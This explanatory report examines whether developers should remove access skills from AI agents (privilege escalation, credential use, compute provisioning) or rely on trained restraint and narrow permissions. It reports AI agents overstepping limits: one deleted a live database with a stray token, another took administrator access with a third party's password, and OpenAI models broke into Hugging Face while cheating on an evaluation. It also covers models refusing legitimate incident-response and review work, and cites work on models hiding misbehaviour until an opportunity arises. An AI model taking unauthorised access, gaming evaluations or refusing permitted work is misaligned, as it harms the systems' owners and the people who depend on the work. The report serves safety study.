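# Withholding Access Skills from AI Agents or Relying on Their Restraint

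## What are access skills, and what are the choices about them?

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a company's database, to work towards an objective over many steps. It chooses each action after seeing the result of the last one. Besides returning text as a chatbot does, an agent can search files, write code and use login keys on someone's behalf, as Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* explains. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) counts credentials among an agent's basic parts, along with the model, the tools and the objective. Without a password or a key, an agent can do very little on a real system.

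Companies use agents to run software systems, defend networks and do research. In all of these jobs, an agent may need more access than it started with, such as a higher level of permission, a password or another machine to work on. Access skills are the skills for getting these things: privilege escalation, credential handling and compute provisioning. An agent that has them can also take access that nobody gave it. Developers can try to keep the skills out of a model, which makes it less able to do useful work, or leave them in and train the model not to misuse them.

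### The three skills

Privilege escalation is the move from a lower to a higher level of permission on a system. On a Linux server, an ordinary account can run programs and edit its own files, but only the administrator account can install system software. An engineer who has to install a security update uses the command sudo to get the administrator's powers for that one job. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes sudo and similar tools as ways to raise a user's privileges for a specific task without granting them permanently. Security specialists mostly use the term for illegitimate escalation, in which someone exploits a software flaw or a careless setting. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, listed this kind among the risks of agents in joint guidance with the National Security Agency and the cyber agencies of four allied countries. But authorized use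 of sudo is also privilege escalation, and an agent that maintains servers will need it often.

Credential handling means finding, using, storing and replacing passwords, keys and tokens (a token is a string of characters that a program sends with each request to prove it is authorized). For example, if a web shop's database password expires every ninety days, someone has to generate a new one, save it in the company's vault, update each program that uses it and cancel the old one. Agents encounter credentials almost everywhere. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers for MCP, a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Of these servers, 88% required credentials, and 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens.

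Compute provisioning is obtaining and configuring machines, cloud accounts or cluster time. Before a release, an agent might rent six extra virtual machines from the company's cloud provider, run the tests on them and shut them down an hour later. The same rental is unsanctioned if the agent charges it to an account whose owner never agreed to pay. The three skills tend to go together, since renting a machine requires a cloud key for an account with permission to spend money.

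### A key in a configuration file

Suppose a company tries overnight to deploy a new version of its billing program, which means putting it onto the servers that run the program. The deployment fails, and an engineer tells an agent to get it working. The agent reads the error log and finds that the deployment had to add a column to a database table, but the account it runs under doesn't have permission to change tables. The agent looks through the project's files for the cause and finds an administrator key for the database in a configuration file. With that key, it could add the column, and the deployment would finish in a minute.

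Nothing in the file shows whether the agent should use the key. If the team put the key there for this purpose, and its written procedure for failed deployments includes using it, then using it is the assigned repair. But if a colleague pasted it in months ago for other work and forgot it, and the team had deliberately kept the deployment account away from the tables after an earlier accident, then using it is unsanctioned access, which is access that an agent takes without authorisation from those entitled to give it. The command, the key and the database's response are the same in both cases. The only difference is what people agreed to, which is recorded in a procedure, a ticket or somebody's memory.

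Something close to this happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. Its coding agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a credential problem. It found a token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live customer database and its backups. The cloud provider, Railway, later restored the data. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*: the request carried a valid token, which was all the company's system could check, so the system treated it like a request from an engineer's terminal or an automated script. *AI Identity* (2026) describes the same gap in MCP, where a tool call carries no verifiable reference to the consent or policy that justified it.

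A command can also look more harmful in a log than it is. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) describes two agents that deleted whole tables from production databases while debugging. The tables were temporary ones that the developer had recently made and meant to rebuild, and a review found both deletions authorised and harmless. The paper defines an agent's mandate as what people have authorised it to accomplish, and its effective authority as what it can actually cause with the tools, credentials and controls in place. An assessor works out the mandate from instructions, tickets, company policy and approved exceptions, which may support an action, contradict it or leave its status unknown. Unknown status is probably common, since for many real configuration files nobody considered whether an agent might use the key inside. Under the paper's scheme, such cases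 call for review and do not automatically count as violations.

Access skills are therefore dual-use, meaning they serve both legitimate and harmful ends. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, trace this overlap across security work, where the planning and analysis that let an agent identify a threat also let it assemble an automated attack. Any agent that can use the administrator key to make the repair can also use it to commit the breach, so a developer who removes the ability to commit the breach also removes the ability to make the repair. A filter that reads only the command cannot distinguish the repair from the breach.

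### Capability, propensity and permission

The breach happens only if all three conditions hold: the agent is able to use the key (capability), the agent tries to use it (propensity), and the system allows it (permission).

Capability is what a model can do when it tries, with good prompting and tools. Propensity is how often it does something in given circumstances, when it could. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally describes the contrast as what a system can do versus what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of a system with strong communication skills but little tendency to manipulate, which will succeed less often at persuasion even though it has the ability. Permission is what the surrounding system lets an agent do, whatever its skill or inclination.

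An agent without the capability overlooks the key, or recognises it but cannot work out how to log in with it. The database is safe, but the deployment stays broken even if the team wanted the agent to use the key. An agent with the capability but a low propensity for unsanctioned access looks for a sign that the team meant the key for this job, finds none, and asks the engineer. Restricting permissions stops the breach at the database itself. The key might work only on the test system, or the live database might reject changes to its tables unless a person has approved them.

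Permission is a setting in a machine, while authorisation is a decision by people entitled to make it. A forgotten key can grant permission without authorisation. At PocketOS, the agent's permission went far beyond its authorisation. Railway issues tokens that cover a whole account, one workspace, a single project, or one environment within a project, and Abdelwahab reports that the token in the file was of the widest kind. A token limited to the test environment could not have touched the live volume. PocketOS had also tried to influence the agent's propensity. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote on X that the agent ran with explicit safety rules in its project configuration.

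A higher score is always better on a test of capability, but a propensity can be too high or too low for a task. Romero and colleagues use a model in which each task has a lower limit b_l and an upper limit b_u, and a system whose propensity has the value θ should succeed when b_l ≤ θ ≤ b_u, provided that nothing else prevents it. Their battery covers 28 propensities, including risk aversion and the need for power, but none that concerns access. The model can still be applied to access if θ stands for an agent's readiness to use credentials that it comes across. An agent commits the breach if its θ is too high, and abandons a repair that the team had authorised if its θ is too low. No fixed value is right for both versions of the configuration file, because the authorised version calls for a high θ and the other for a low one, so a developer wants an agent whose readiness depends on the authorisation.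 Learned restraint therefore means a low propensity, produced by training, to use access skills beyond what people have authorised, and a general reluctance to use keys would be a poor substitute.

How well permissions limit an agent can also depend on the model's skills and inclinations, because restrictions on an account fail if the agent can reach a more powerful credential and is able and inclined to use it. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, gave small open-weight models accounts with restricted rights and planted an administrator-level credential in an application table. In most of the 4,032 trials the agent never saw the credential, but in 24 it found and used it. It usually did so after the database had refused a request, and usually to make the kind of table change that the billing deployment needed.

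### The choices

The earliest option is data filtering, in which a developer leaves material on the subject out of the training text so that the model does not learn the skill. If the model is already trained, the developer can try to erase the skill through further training, which is called unlearning. Both are forms of capability removal, which means keeping a skill out of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts to store what the model learns.

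A developer can also keep the skills but restrict their availability. Vetted security teams might get a model that has them, while everyone else gets either a model that lacks them or the same model behind a safety classifier. The classifier is a separate model that checks requests or actions and blocks those it flags as dangerous. At the billing company, the agent that repairs deployments would have access skills, and the one that answers customers' email would not.

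The organisation that deploys an agent is mostly responsible for restricting its permissions. The guiding rule, least privilege, is decades old and gives each user or program only the access its job requires. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent cannot misuse a credential the operator never issued, however well it reasons, so the protection should last as agents grow more capable. This is true of credentials the operator knows about, but the forgotten key was not one of them. Practice also falls far short of the rule. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a finding that 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub held more privilege than they needed. Carelessness may explain some of this, but permissions are also harder to limit for general-purpose agents, which take on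 many kinds of task and whose needs can change as the work turns up new sub-goals. A single set of permissions wide enough for all of those tasks will often be too wide for any one of them.

The remaining choice is to rely on learned restraint, where the agent keeps the skills and training makes it unlikely to go beyond what people have authorised. A sensible organisation will combine this with tight permissions. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) group the arguments a developer might give for a system's safety in a similar way: the system cannot cause the harm in any realistic setting, it cannot do so given the controls around it, or it would not do so although it could. They were writing about catastrophes, but the same categories apply to an agent with access to a billing database. They expect developers to rely on the first argument while systems are weak and to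 move towards the last as systems grow more powerful.

The argument for removing an access skill is that the protection doesn't depend on the model's inclinations. A model that cannot use a key does no harm with it, even if an attacker has slipped instructions into its input, its training went wrong in a way nobody noticed, or the operator set the permissions too wide. Nobody has to establish whether the model would judge the authorisation correctly. The claim that a model lacks a skill can also be tested fairly directly. In the procedure that Clymer and colleagues set out, a red team (testers who play the adversary) lists the ways a system could do the harm, devises smaller tasks that stand in for them, and trains the model to perform those tasks. A model that still fails probably lacks the skill. However, testers will not think of every route to the harm, or of every piece of supporting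 software that users may later build around the model. The inability also has to last even if the model keeps learning in use.

The case for restraint is that an agent without the skill always leaves the broken deployment unrepaired, while one that keeps the skill can repair it when the team wants. It can also try to find out whether to make the repair by reading the ticket and the procedure, or by asking, which a permission fixed in advance cannot do. But safety then depends on how the agent behaves, including in situations that nobody tested. Clymer and colleagues point to conditions in use that differ from those in testing, and to rare inputs that testers never tried and that trigger serious misbehaviour. They also consider a model that deliberately behaves well until it has a good opportunity to misbehave. Even without such intent, a mistake about authorisation can defeat restraint. SecurityWeek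 reports that an Anthropic model used a password stored on a third party's system to gain administrator access, having mistaken the system for part of its exercise.

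## Which legitimate jobs need access skills?

Almost any job on a real system involves access, but jobs differ in how much of it the agent has to work out. In routine use, the agent gets access in a way that somebody set up beforehand. It might run one approved command with sudo, ask a vault to issue a new password, or start a machine from a pool with a spending limit. In open-ended use, the agent has to find the credential, the machine or the way to a higher permission by itself. A model without access skills would fail at open-ended use. It could probably still handle much routine use, because calling a ready-made tool that replaces a key takes little more skill than calling any other tool.

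### Operations

An ordinary deployment uses all three access skills, but only in routine ways. The agent logs in to the store that holds the finished program, uses a higher permission to install it on the live servers, and starts extra machines so that the new version can run before the old one stops. If the login fails, the agent has nothing to install. Without the higher permission, it can prepare the release, but somebody else has to install it. Without extra machines, it may have to take the service offline during the change. Many companies have scripted these steps, so the agent mainly has to start the script and read its output.

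General system administration is less predictable. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) describes a platform for testing attacks on agents, which includes a Linux system with several users. Everyday tasks there include checking and changing file permissions, configuring user accounts' command lines and making backups, and they expose the agent to private login keys and application credentials. The sandbox in *SysAdmin* (2026) covers maintenance, troubleshooting, configuration and security, and gives the model access to every file. A model that avoided all secrets could not repair a program whose configuration file holds the wrong password.

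The main benchmarks do not label their tasks by access skill, so their designs allow only a rough estimate of how often such work depends on access. Two of them keep the agent's permissions narrow. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) gave agents an hour for each of 20 repair tasks on three business applications. The applications ran on Kubernetes, software for running programs across a group of machines. The agent could read logs and measurements, but it had no general credentials for the cluster and made its repairs through interfaces chosen for the task. A repair passed only if the service recovered under continuing traffic, the fix survived a restart, and the agent stayed within its permitted scope. An agent that solved a database problem by granting overly broad rights therefore failed the task.

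*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested longer stretches of work. The agent looks after a live application for 90 minutes while about sixty faults arrive, with around six active at once. Its 19 tools include ones for restarting services, rolling them back and running more copies of them. For each fault, the agent earns a third of the credit for linking it to the right alerts, another third for then finding the cause, and the rest for completing the repair. A single attempt at a forbidden operation, such as opening protected secrets, halves the score for the whole run.

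Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave agents far more access in *InfraBench*. Every agent had root, the Linux administrator account, and logins to neighbouring machines. The 12 tasks include restoring power to a server, setting up a storage system and correcting a cluster's job scheduler. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) varied the access in *Permission Denied*. They ran 12 agents on 89 command-line tasks from the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1, first as root, then from an ordinary account, and finally under a lockdown in which the ordinary account could write to only a few folders and reach only listed websites.

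| Benchmark | Access at the start | Tasks that depend on access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | Task-specific interfaces, no general cluster credentials | 3 of 20 involve faulty database rights | Best configuration repaired 64.3% |
| Tian and colleagues | 19 tools, protected secrets off limits | About 4.6% of faults concern authentication | Best method scored 41.3 out of 100 |
| Gao and colleagues | Root and logins to other machines | Unknown, since all 12 start with root | Mean scores from 45.5% to 89.2% |
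| Davidovich and colleagues | Root, ordinary account or lockdown | 39 of 89 standard solutions fail under lockdown | Average success on solvable tasks: 72.5% as root, 66.9% without it |

Faults in access rights were no harder to repair than other faults when the agent had the right interface. Agents passed 43% of their attempts at the three database-rights tasks in Incident-Arena, compared with 38% across all 20 tasks. More access would not have prevented many of the failures. In 55% of the attempts with usable records, the agent carried out every action in the reference solution, yet 41% of those attempts still failed. About half of these failures occurred because the agent stopped before the service had recovered. In SRE-Marathon, agents often found the cause of a fault but almost never finished the repair during the four to twelve minutes that the fault stayed active. Tian and colleagues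 note that agents repaired up to 78.5% of faults on SREGym, an earlier benchmark that presents one fault at a time.

Taking away root lowered average success by 5.6 percentage points on the 82 tasks that remained solvable under lockdown, and adding the other restrictions lowered it by only another 1.8. The remaining seven tasks became impossible under lockdown because they required something the policy forbade. Agents seldom gave up when the system blocked them. They built missing tools from source code in their own folders or looked for substitute data. On the 32 solvable tasks whose standard solution no longer worked, the average cost rose to 1.75 times the original without root and 2.59 times under lockdown.

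These agents lost a permission but kept their skills, so the experiment measures the value of having root, not of knowing how to obtain it. An operator can grant root at the start, as Terminal-Bench normally does, so that the agent never has to raise its permissions. But an agent with permanent root can do more damage by mistake than one that uses sudo for a single command. A company whose agents had no way to raise their permissions would have to choose between giving them permanent root and accepting the losses that Davidovich and colleagues measured.

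### Security

Penetration testers break into a client's systems at the client's request, to find weaknesses before a criminal does. Their job requires open-ended use of access skills. A tester who starts with an ordinary employee's login may look for passwords in files, try them on other machines and work up to an administrator account. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the UK AI Security Institute builds simulated networks with outdated software, configuration errors and reused credentials to test models on this kind of work. A model without credential handling or privilege escalation could list known weaknesses in a network, but it could not show that an attacker could use one to reach the next. Compute provisioning matters less for this job because the testing firm can rent any machines it needs in advance.

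Checking that a flaw is real sometimes requires only an input that makes the program crash, and this is often enough for a programmer to fix it. To show that an attacker could take control, someone has to write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something unauthorised. ExploitGym, a benchmark that Anthropic used, contains 869 problems that test this skill. Each gives the agent the source code and an input that triggers the flaw, and asks it to run unauthorised code and read a secret outside its authorised reach. Of these problems, 186 concern the core of Linux, where an exploit typically turns an ordinary account into root. A company that fixes every reported flaw could do without exploits, but one with thousands of reports and few programmers needs to know which flaws an attacker could use, and for that it needs an agent capable of privilege escalation in open-ended use.

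Incident response, which means containing a break-in and finding out what happened, mostly requires the routine powers of an administrator. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, had to do this in July 2026 after OpenAI models broke into its systems while trying to cheat on an evaluation, as OpenAI later confirmed. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team cancelled and replaced the affected credentials, rebuilt the compromised machines and tightened the rules on what may run on its clusters. To take these steps, an agent would need to know how to handle credentials and provision compute, and it would need an administrator's permissions.

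The team's difficulty came earlier, when it tried to work out what the intruder had touched. It wanted AI agents to read a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried commercial models, but they blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands and exploit code. Hugging Face complained that the providers' guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". It switched to GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. The analysis took hours, when it would usually take days. Fortune (2026) said only that the model that blocked the requests came from a leading US company, while *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* names Claude Opus and Fable, both made by Anthropic.

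The blocked task required the agents to read a log and recognise stolen passwords and raised privileges in it, but not to use or raise any themselves. A model that knew a lot about attacks but had no practical access skills might have done it well, if training can separate the two. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, puts some of the blame on Hugging Face for not getting the exemption that Anthropic offers to verified defenders. But an exemption helps only if the team has it before the attack, and the log would still have gone to an outside company with the credentials in it.

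### Research

A researcher who trains models on a shared cluster seldom needs administrator rights. A scheduling program such as Slurm takes a request for, for example, eight graphics processors for twelve hours and starts the job when they become free. An agent in this role needs compute provisioning up to its quota and routine use of a few credentials, such as a cluster login and a token for downloading a restricted dataset. Without compute provisioning, it could still write the experiment, but a person would have to submit every run, including repeats after a crash, which would remove much of the benefit of an agent that works overnight. The staff who keep the cluster running need more access, since an ordinary user cannot reconfigure the scheduler or restart a machine that has stopped responding.

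Restricted permissions can also hinder research that depends on unusual software. Davidovich and colleagues ran one agent, based on GPT-5.6 Luna, 100 times on a task that uses an old machine-learning library called Caffe to train an image classifier. It succeeded in 90% of runs with root and an open network, and in 29% under lockdown. On a second task, compiling a large program, the success rate stayed at 84% under lockdown, but the median cost nearly tripled. Lockdown restricts the network and the file system as well as the account, so the loss of root may explain only part of these differences. An administrator could prevent most of the trouble by installing the software beforehand, but research often requires software that nobody anticipated.

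### What safety classifiers block

Anthropic's tests on FrontierBench v0.1, a set of 74 difficult command-line tasks, show how often safety classifiers interrupt legitimate work. Anthropic reports that classifiers flagged 42% of calls to Claude Fable 5, affecting 26% of attempts, and 5% of calls to Claude Opus 5, affecting 4% of attempts. Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answered the flagged calls. Fable 5 scored 33.7% and Opus 5 scored 44.4%, although their scores were within about a point of each other on three other coding benchmarks (SWE-bench Pro, DeepSWE and FrontierCode). The substitutions may explain much of the gap.

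These percentages are weak evidence about operations. FrontierBench leans towards science and engineering, with tasks in computational biology, physics simulation and graphics-processor performance. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* adds that Fable 5's classifiers screened for biology, chemistry and AI model engineering as well as cybersecurity, so many of the flagged calls may have had nothing to do with access. The rate also depends on how cautious the developer chooses to be. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol triggered no classifier on the same tasks. Anthropic says the classifiers on the later Fable 5.1 will keep blocking some harmless uses because the company wanted a wider safety margin for a more capable model.

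Refusals were less of a problem in operations work. Fu and colleagues occasionally met refusals on cybersecurity grounds while agents were repairing ordinary outages, but retrying usually solved the problem. They had more trouble when they asked models to check the records of all 3,000 attempts for cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 696 of the records, Claude Opus 5 refused 138, GPT-6 Astra refused 11, and Gemini 3.8 Flash refused none. As at Hugging Face, a model that only had to read about technical work refused more often than the models that did it. In Davidovich and colleagues' experiments, Opus 4.8 answered 29.9% of the requests meant for Fable 5, but failures caused by the classifiers lowered each agent's success rate by at most 2.2 points.

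Refusals are an imperfect guide to how much legitimate work would suffer if a model lost its access skills. A classifier can block log analysis that needs no access skills and that a model without them might do well. Classifiers also let through most everyday uses of sudo and passwords, some of which a model without the skills might get wrong.

### When arranged access is enough

Much operations work needs only narrow, pre-arranged uses of a credential. An operator could therefore try to avoid open-ended use by setting up an access route for each job in advance.

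Key rotation suits this approach well. To replace the web shop's database password, the agent requests a new one from the vault, which creates it, sets it in the database and stores it. The agent then tells each program on a list to fetch the new password, checks that they all still work, and cancels the old one. It never has to see or search for a password. An ordinary script could do the same without a language model.

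The list may be incomplete, however. A script that sends monthly invoices might have its own copy of the old password, and it would then fail the next time it runs, perhaps three weeks after the rotation. The agent could prevent this by searching the company's files for copies of the password, but an intruder would use the same skill. The agent could instead keep the old password valid for another month and check the database's login records for programs missing from the list that still use it. Good records can therefore replace the search, but the rotation takes longer, and after a break-in there may be no time for that. A company that keeps every key in a vault can replace them all at once, while one with keys scattered through its configuration files has to search for them.

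An unfamiliar outage is harder to prepare for. The best configuration in Incident-Arena repaired 64.3% of the outages through narrow interfaces. But Fu and colleagues knew each fault when they chose the interface, and they checked that a scripted repair worked through it. An operator preparing for next month's outage doesn't know what the fault will be. In the billing deployment, for example, no one discovered the missing right to change tables until the deployment failed.

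The agent can still do most of the work. It can read the error log, identify the missing right and ask the engineer on call to grant it for an hour. The engineer might answer within two minutes at a large company, but not until morning at a small one. The company could shorten the wait by deciding in advance which temporary rights the agent may have on request. Many unfamiliar outages would then require only routine use again.

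The agent still has to understand permissions to ask for the right one. A model that had learned nothing about them might keep repeating the failed command, or report only that the deployment did not work. An agent that can name the missing permission already knows part of what it would need to get that permission without asking. But an agent whose access is arranged for it does not have to hunt for stray keys or exploit flaws, and the repairs in Incident-Arena required neither.

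## How can a skill be kept out of a model or removed from it?

A developer whose agents work only through arranged access could try to leave the skills for open-ended use out of the model. The best time to do this is during pretraining, the first phase of training, when a model learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text. The developer can filter that text, or use some of it to train the model against the unwanted subject. After pretraining, the developer can only try to remove the skills, which is called unlearning. Researchers have tested these methods mostly on biology and medicine, because even small experimental models learn these subjects well enough to be worth testing.

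### Filtering whole documents

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep models from learning biology that could help someone build a weapon. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (weights), on 550 billion tokens of text. A token here is a word or part of a word, not the kind that programs use to log in.

The filter had two stages. First, a program searched each document for terms such as "pathogen" on a blocklist that another language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the unwanted subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms went straight into the training text. A small classifier could then check whether the rest were really about dangerous biology. For most of pretraining, O'Brien and colleagues skipped this second stage and removed every document the blocklist caught, which was 8.4% of the total. For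 one version of the model, they used the classifier in a short final phase to keep harmless biology documents that the blocklist had caught. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training.

The filtered models did no better than chance when they judged possible answers to questions about dangerous biology one at a time. Their scores on general knowledge, everyday reasoning and reading comprehension did not fall, though none of these tests involved writing code. O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models on the missing subject, as an attacker might. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, on about 300 million tokens, which was more than ten times as much as models with other safeguards. Further training on general Wikipedia articles undid one of those other safeguards, but it did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

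Filtering whole documents also throws away a lot of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Deep Ignorance classifier caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Raising the threshold for flagging a document would spare more harmless documents but let more hazardous ones through.

### Filtering single tokens

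A model can learn about an unwanted subject from two sentences in a long, otherwise harmless document. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, mention that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English pages, picked up some French from phrases quoted in those pages. The researchers therefore filtered tokens instead of documents, because they wanted their models to learn biology but no medicine.

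The researchers first labeled individual words as medical or not. On a sample of documents, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They marked the words that activated medical features, then trained a small classifier to reproduce these labels and ran it over the whole training text. In one version of the method, the model still reads the marked words but does not learn to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaces each marked word, so the model never sees it. If applied to access skills, the second version might leave a guide to running a web server intact except for the lines on reading a password out of a file.

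Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. When placeholders replaced the filtered text, the largest model predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Dropping whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to cutting the computing power to 1/30. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They did slightly worse in biology but not measurably worse in other sciences or non-science subjects. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew.

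The method depends on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some of them, even a small rise in the error rate made the filter noticeably less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing more text, but the model then gets somewhat worse at everything else.

### Unlearning after training

Filtering requires a new pretraining run, which is very expensive for a large model, while unlearning needs only a short period of further training. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published a test of unlearning and a method for doing it in *The WMDP Benchmark*. The test has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack. Their first method pushed the model's internal activity on dangerous text towards that of a novice. They later replaced it with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning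 (RMU), which pushes the activity towards a random target and became the usual baseline for other unlearning methods.

Training works by reducing a number called the loss. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, write the loss for RMU as follows:

L = L_F + α · L_R

L_F = E_{x ∼ D_F} [ Σ_{t ∈ x} ‖ M_updated(t) − c·u ‖² ]

L_R = E_{x ∼ D_R} [ Σ_{t ∈ x} ‖ M_updated(t) − M_frozen(t) ‖² ]

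D_F is the forget set, a collection of texts on the unwanted subject, and D_R is the retain set, a collection of ordinary texts. In these formulas, x is one text from a set and t is one token in that text. E is the average over the texts, and Σ is the sum over the tokens in each text. Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. M_updated(t) is the list that a chosen layer produces for token t in the model being trained, and M_frozen(t) is the list from the same layer in an untouched copy of the original model. The double bars with the small 2 give the squared distance between two lists.

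The target for unwanted text is c·u, where u is a list of random numbers scaled to a length of one and c is a positive number that sets the target's length. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* explains that the developer draws u once, before training, and keeps it fixed. The first term, L_F, reaches zero only if every token of unwanted text produces the same meaningless activations. The second term, L_R, stays at zero as long as the model processes ordinary text as it did before. The number α sets the weight of the second term. If α is too small, unlearning damages the whole model, and if it is too large, the unwanted knowledge survives.

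The layers after the chosen one then receive meaningless input. According to *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024), this lowers the model's confidence in every possible next token, so it gives wrong or nonsensical answers. The loss does not require removing information about the subject from the earlier layers.

Li and colleagues' first method, RMU, looked very effective on a model with 7 billion parameters. It cut the score on the cyber questions from 42.9% to 24.9%, about the 25% expected from guessing, while the score on a broad knowledge test fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. RMU has not worked as reliably on newer models. Atil and colleagues applied it to four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and measured how much each forgot and how much other knowledge it kept, combined into one score from 0 to 1. The score rose from 0.28 to 0.40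 for Mistral-7B but changed by at most 0.01 for the other three.

### Suppression during pretraining

Filtering leaves a model ignorant of a subject but does not make the subject harder to learn later. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to make medicine harder to learn by training against it during pretraining. They removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one reversed step on the most medical quarter of the removed text. An ordinary step adjusts the weights to make the correct next token more likely, and the reversed step, called gradient ascent, makes it less likely.

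Gradient ascent on a finished model tends to damage its other abilities. When gradient ascent steps are mixed with ordinary steps during pretraining, the ordinary steps keep teaching the model everything else, which may be why the damage stayed small. Training software also keeps a running record of recent adjustments to guide the next one, and the damage to the model's abilities in biology was far worse when both kinds of step shared one record.

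Glarou and Jaggi trained models of four sizes, and the table gives results for the largest, which has 1.03 billion parameters. The middle columns show how much worse each model was than an unfiltered one at assigning a high probability to the correct answers. The last column shows how many tokens of medical papers each model had to be trained on to predict such papers as well as the unfiltered model.

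| Method | Medical questions | Biology questions | Other subjects | Tokens to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +4.69 | +1.13 | +0.16 | 0.15 million |
| Document filtering with suppression | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.16 | 2.09 million |

In the largest model, recovering the lost medical knowledge took about 20 times as much retraining after suppression as after filtering alone, up from about 3 times in the smallest. Suppression harmed biology only slightly more than filtering did. RMU damaged medical knowledge the most at first, but retraining restored it almost as quickly as after filtering alone. A low score straight after removal is therefore weak evidence of how long the removal will last. All the models were tiny by commercial standards, and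 medicine was the only subject removed.

### Can access skills be separated from ordinary knowledge?

Medicine suits filtering because much of it consists of facts that rarely appear elsewhere. A model that has never read about a drug cannot work out the right dose from general biology. O'Brien and colleagues suspect their filter worked because the knowledge it removed was precise and came from a small share of the documents. In other researchers' experiments, filtering protected less well against tendencies such as toxic language, which require no specific knowledge.

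Access skills are mostly procedures that combine ordinary knowledge of shells, networks and accounts. To make the billing repair with the administrator key, an agent has to search the project's files, recognise a line that holds a password, log in to the database and add a column. A beginner's guide to Linux explains how to search files, many harmless programs read their passwords from a configuration file, and any database manual covers logging in and adding columns. None of this material is about taking access, and a model trained on nothing like it would be a poor programmer. The same is true of compute provisioning, because an agent would use the same command to rent a machine whether or not it was authorised to.

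The argument is weaker for skills that have their own literature. Some of the cyber questions in Li and colleagues' benchmark are about Mimikatz, a program that extracts passwords from the memory of Windows computers, and BloodHound, which maps routes from an ordinary account to an administrator's. A filter could remove most pages about these tools without removing the database manuals. It could also remove published recipes for gaining root access from an ordinary Linux account. However, an agent can also find flaws by reading a program's source code, as programmers do when looking for bugs. A filter would therefore probably remove some known methods of illegitimate privilege escalation but leave credential handling and compute provisioning largely intact.

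A skill can be largely removed even when it overlaps heavily with knowledge the model should keep. Rathi and Radford removed most of a model's medical knowledge with little loss in biology. How well removal works depends on how much of the unwanted skill the model can rebuild from the remaining text. In a small test described in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained a model on children's stories, leaving out all those on certain topics. The filtered model still predicted stories about a deadline, one of the missing topics, as well as an ordinary model does after 65% of its training, because the other stories had taught it most of what it needed.

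Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found a similar pattern in models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They left viral proteins out of the training data and tested whether the models could still predict the effects of mutations in those proteins. In the larger models, filtering worsened predictions of viral fitness more than predictions of protein stability. A plausible reason is that a model can learn about stability from proteins of every kind. Similarly, a model can learn how to log in to a database from text that has nothing to do with break-ins.

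Removing knowledge might also weaken restraint, because an agent that does not recognise a password cannot take special care with it. Rathi and Radford's results are partly reassuring. Their token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions while still answering others, and those trained with placeholders refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model. The filtered models could tell that a text was medical, probably because it looked unfamiliar, but they had trouble telling one branch of medicine from another. An agent that could recognise only that a task involves credentials might learn to refuse all such tasks, but it would find it harder to refuse only the unauthorised ones, because that requires distinctions within the subject.

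### Direct tests on cybersecurity and code

Experiments on cybersecurity are fewer and less realistic. Shilov and colleagues developed selective gradient masking, which reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. During training, text labelled as covering that subject can change only the reserved part, which the developer later sets to zero. The method tolerates labelling errors better than filtering does, because unlabelled text on the subject also tends to change mainly the reserved part. They used it to remove Spanish from a model trained on bilingual stories, and biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, but did not try to remove cyber skills. In the Wikipedia test, the model needed about 6% more computing power to reach the same level on other subjects.

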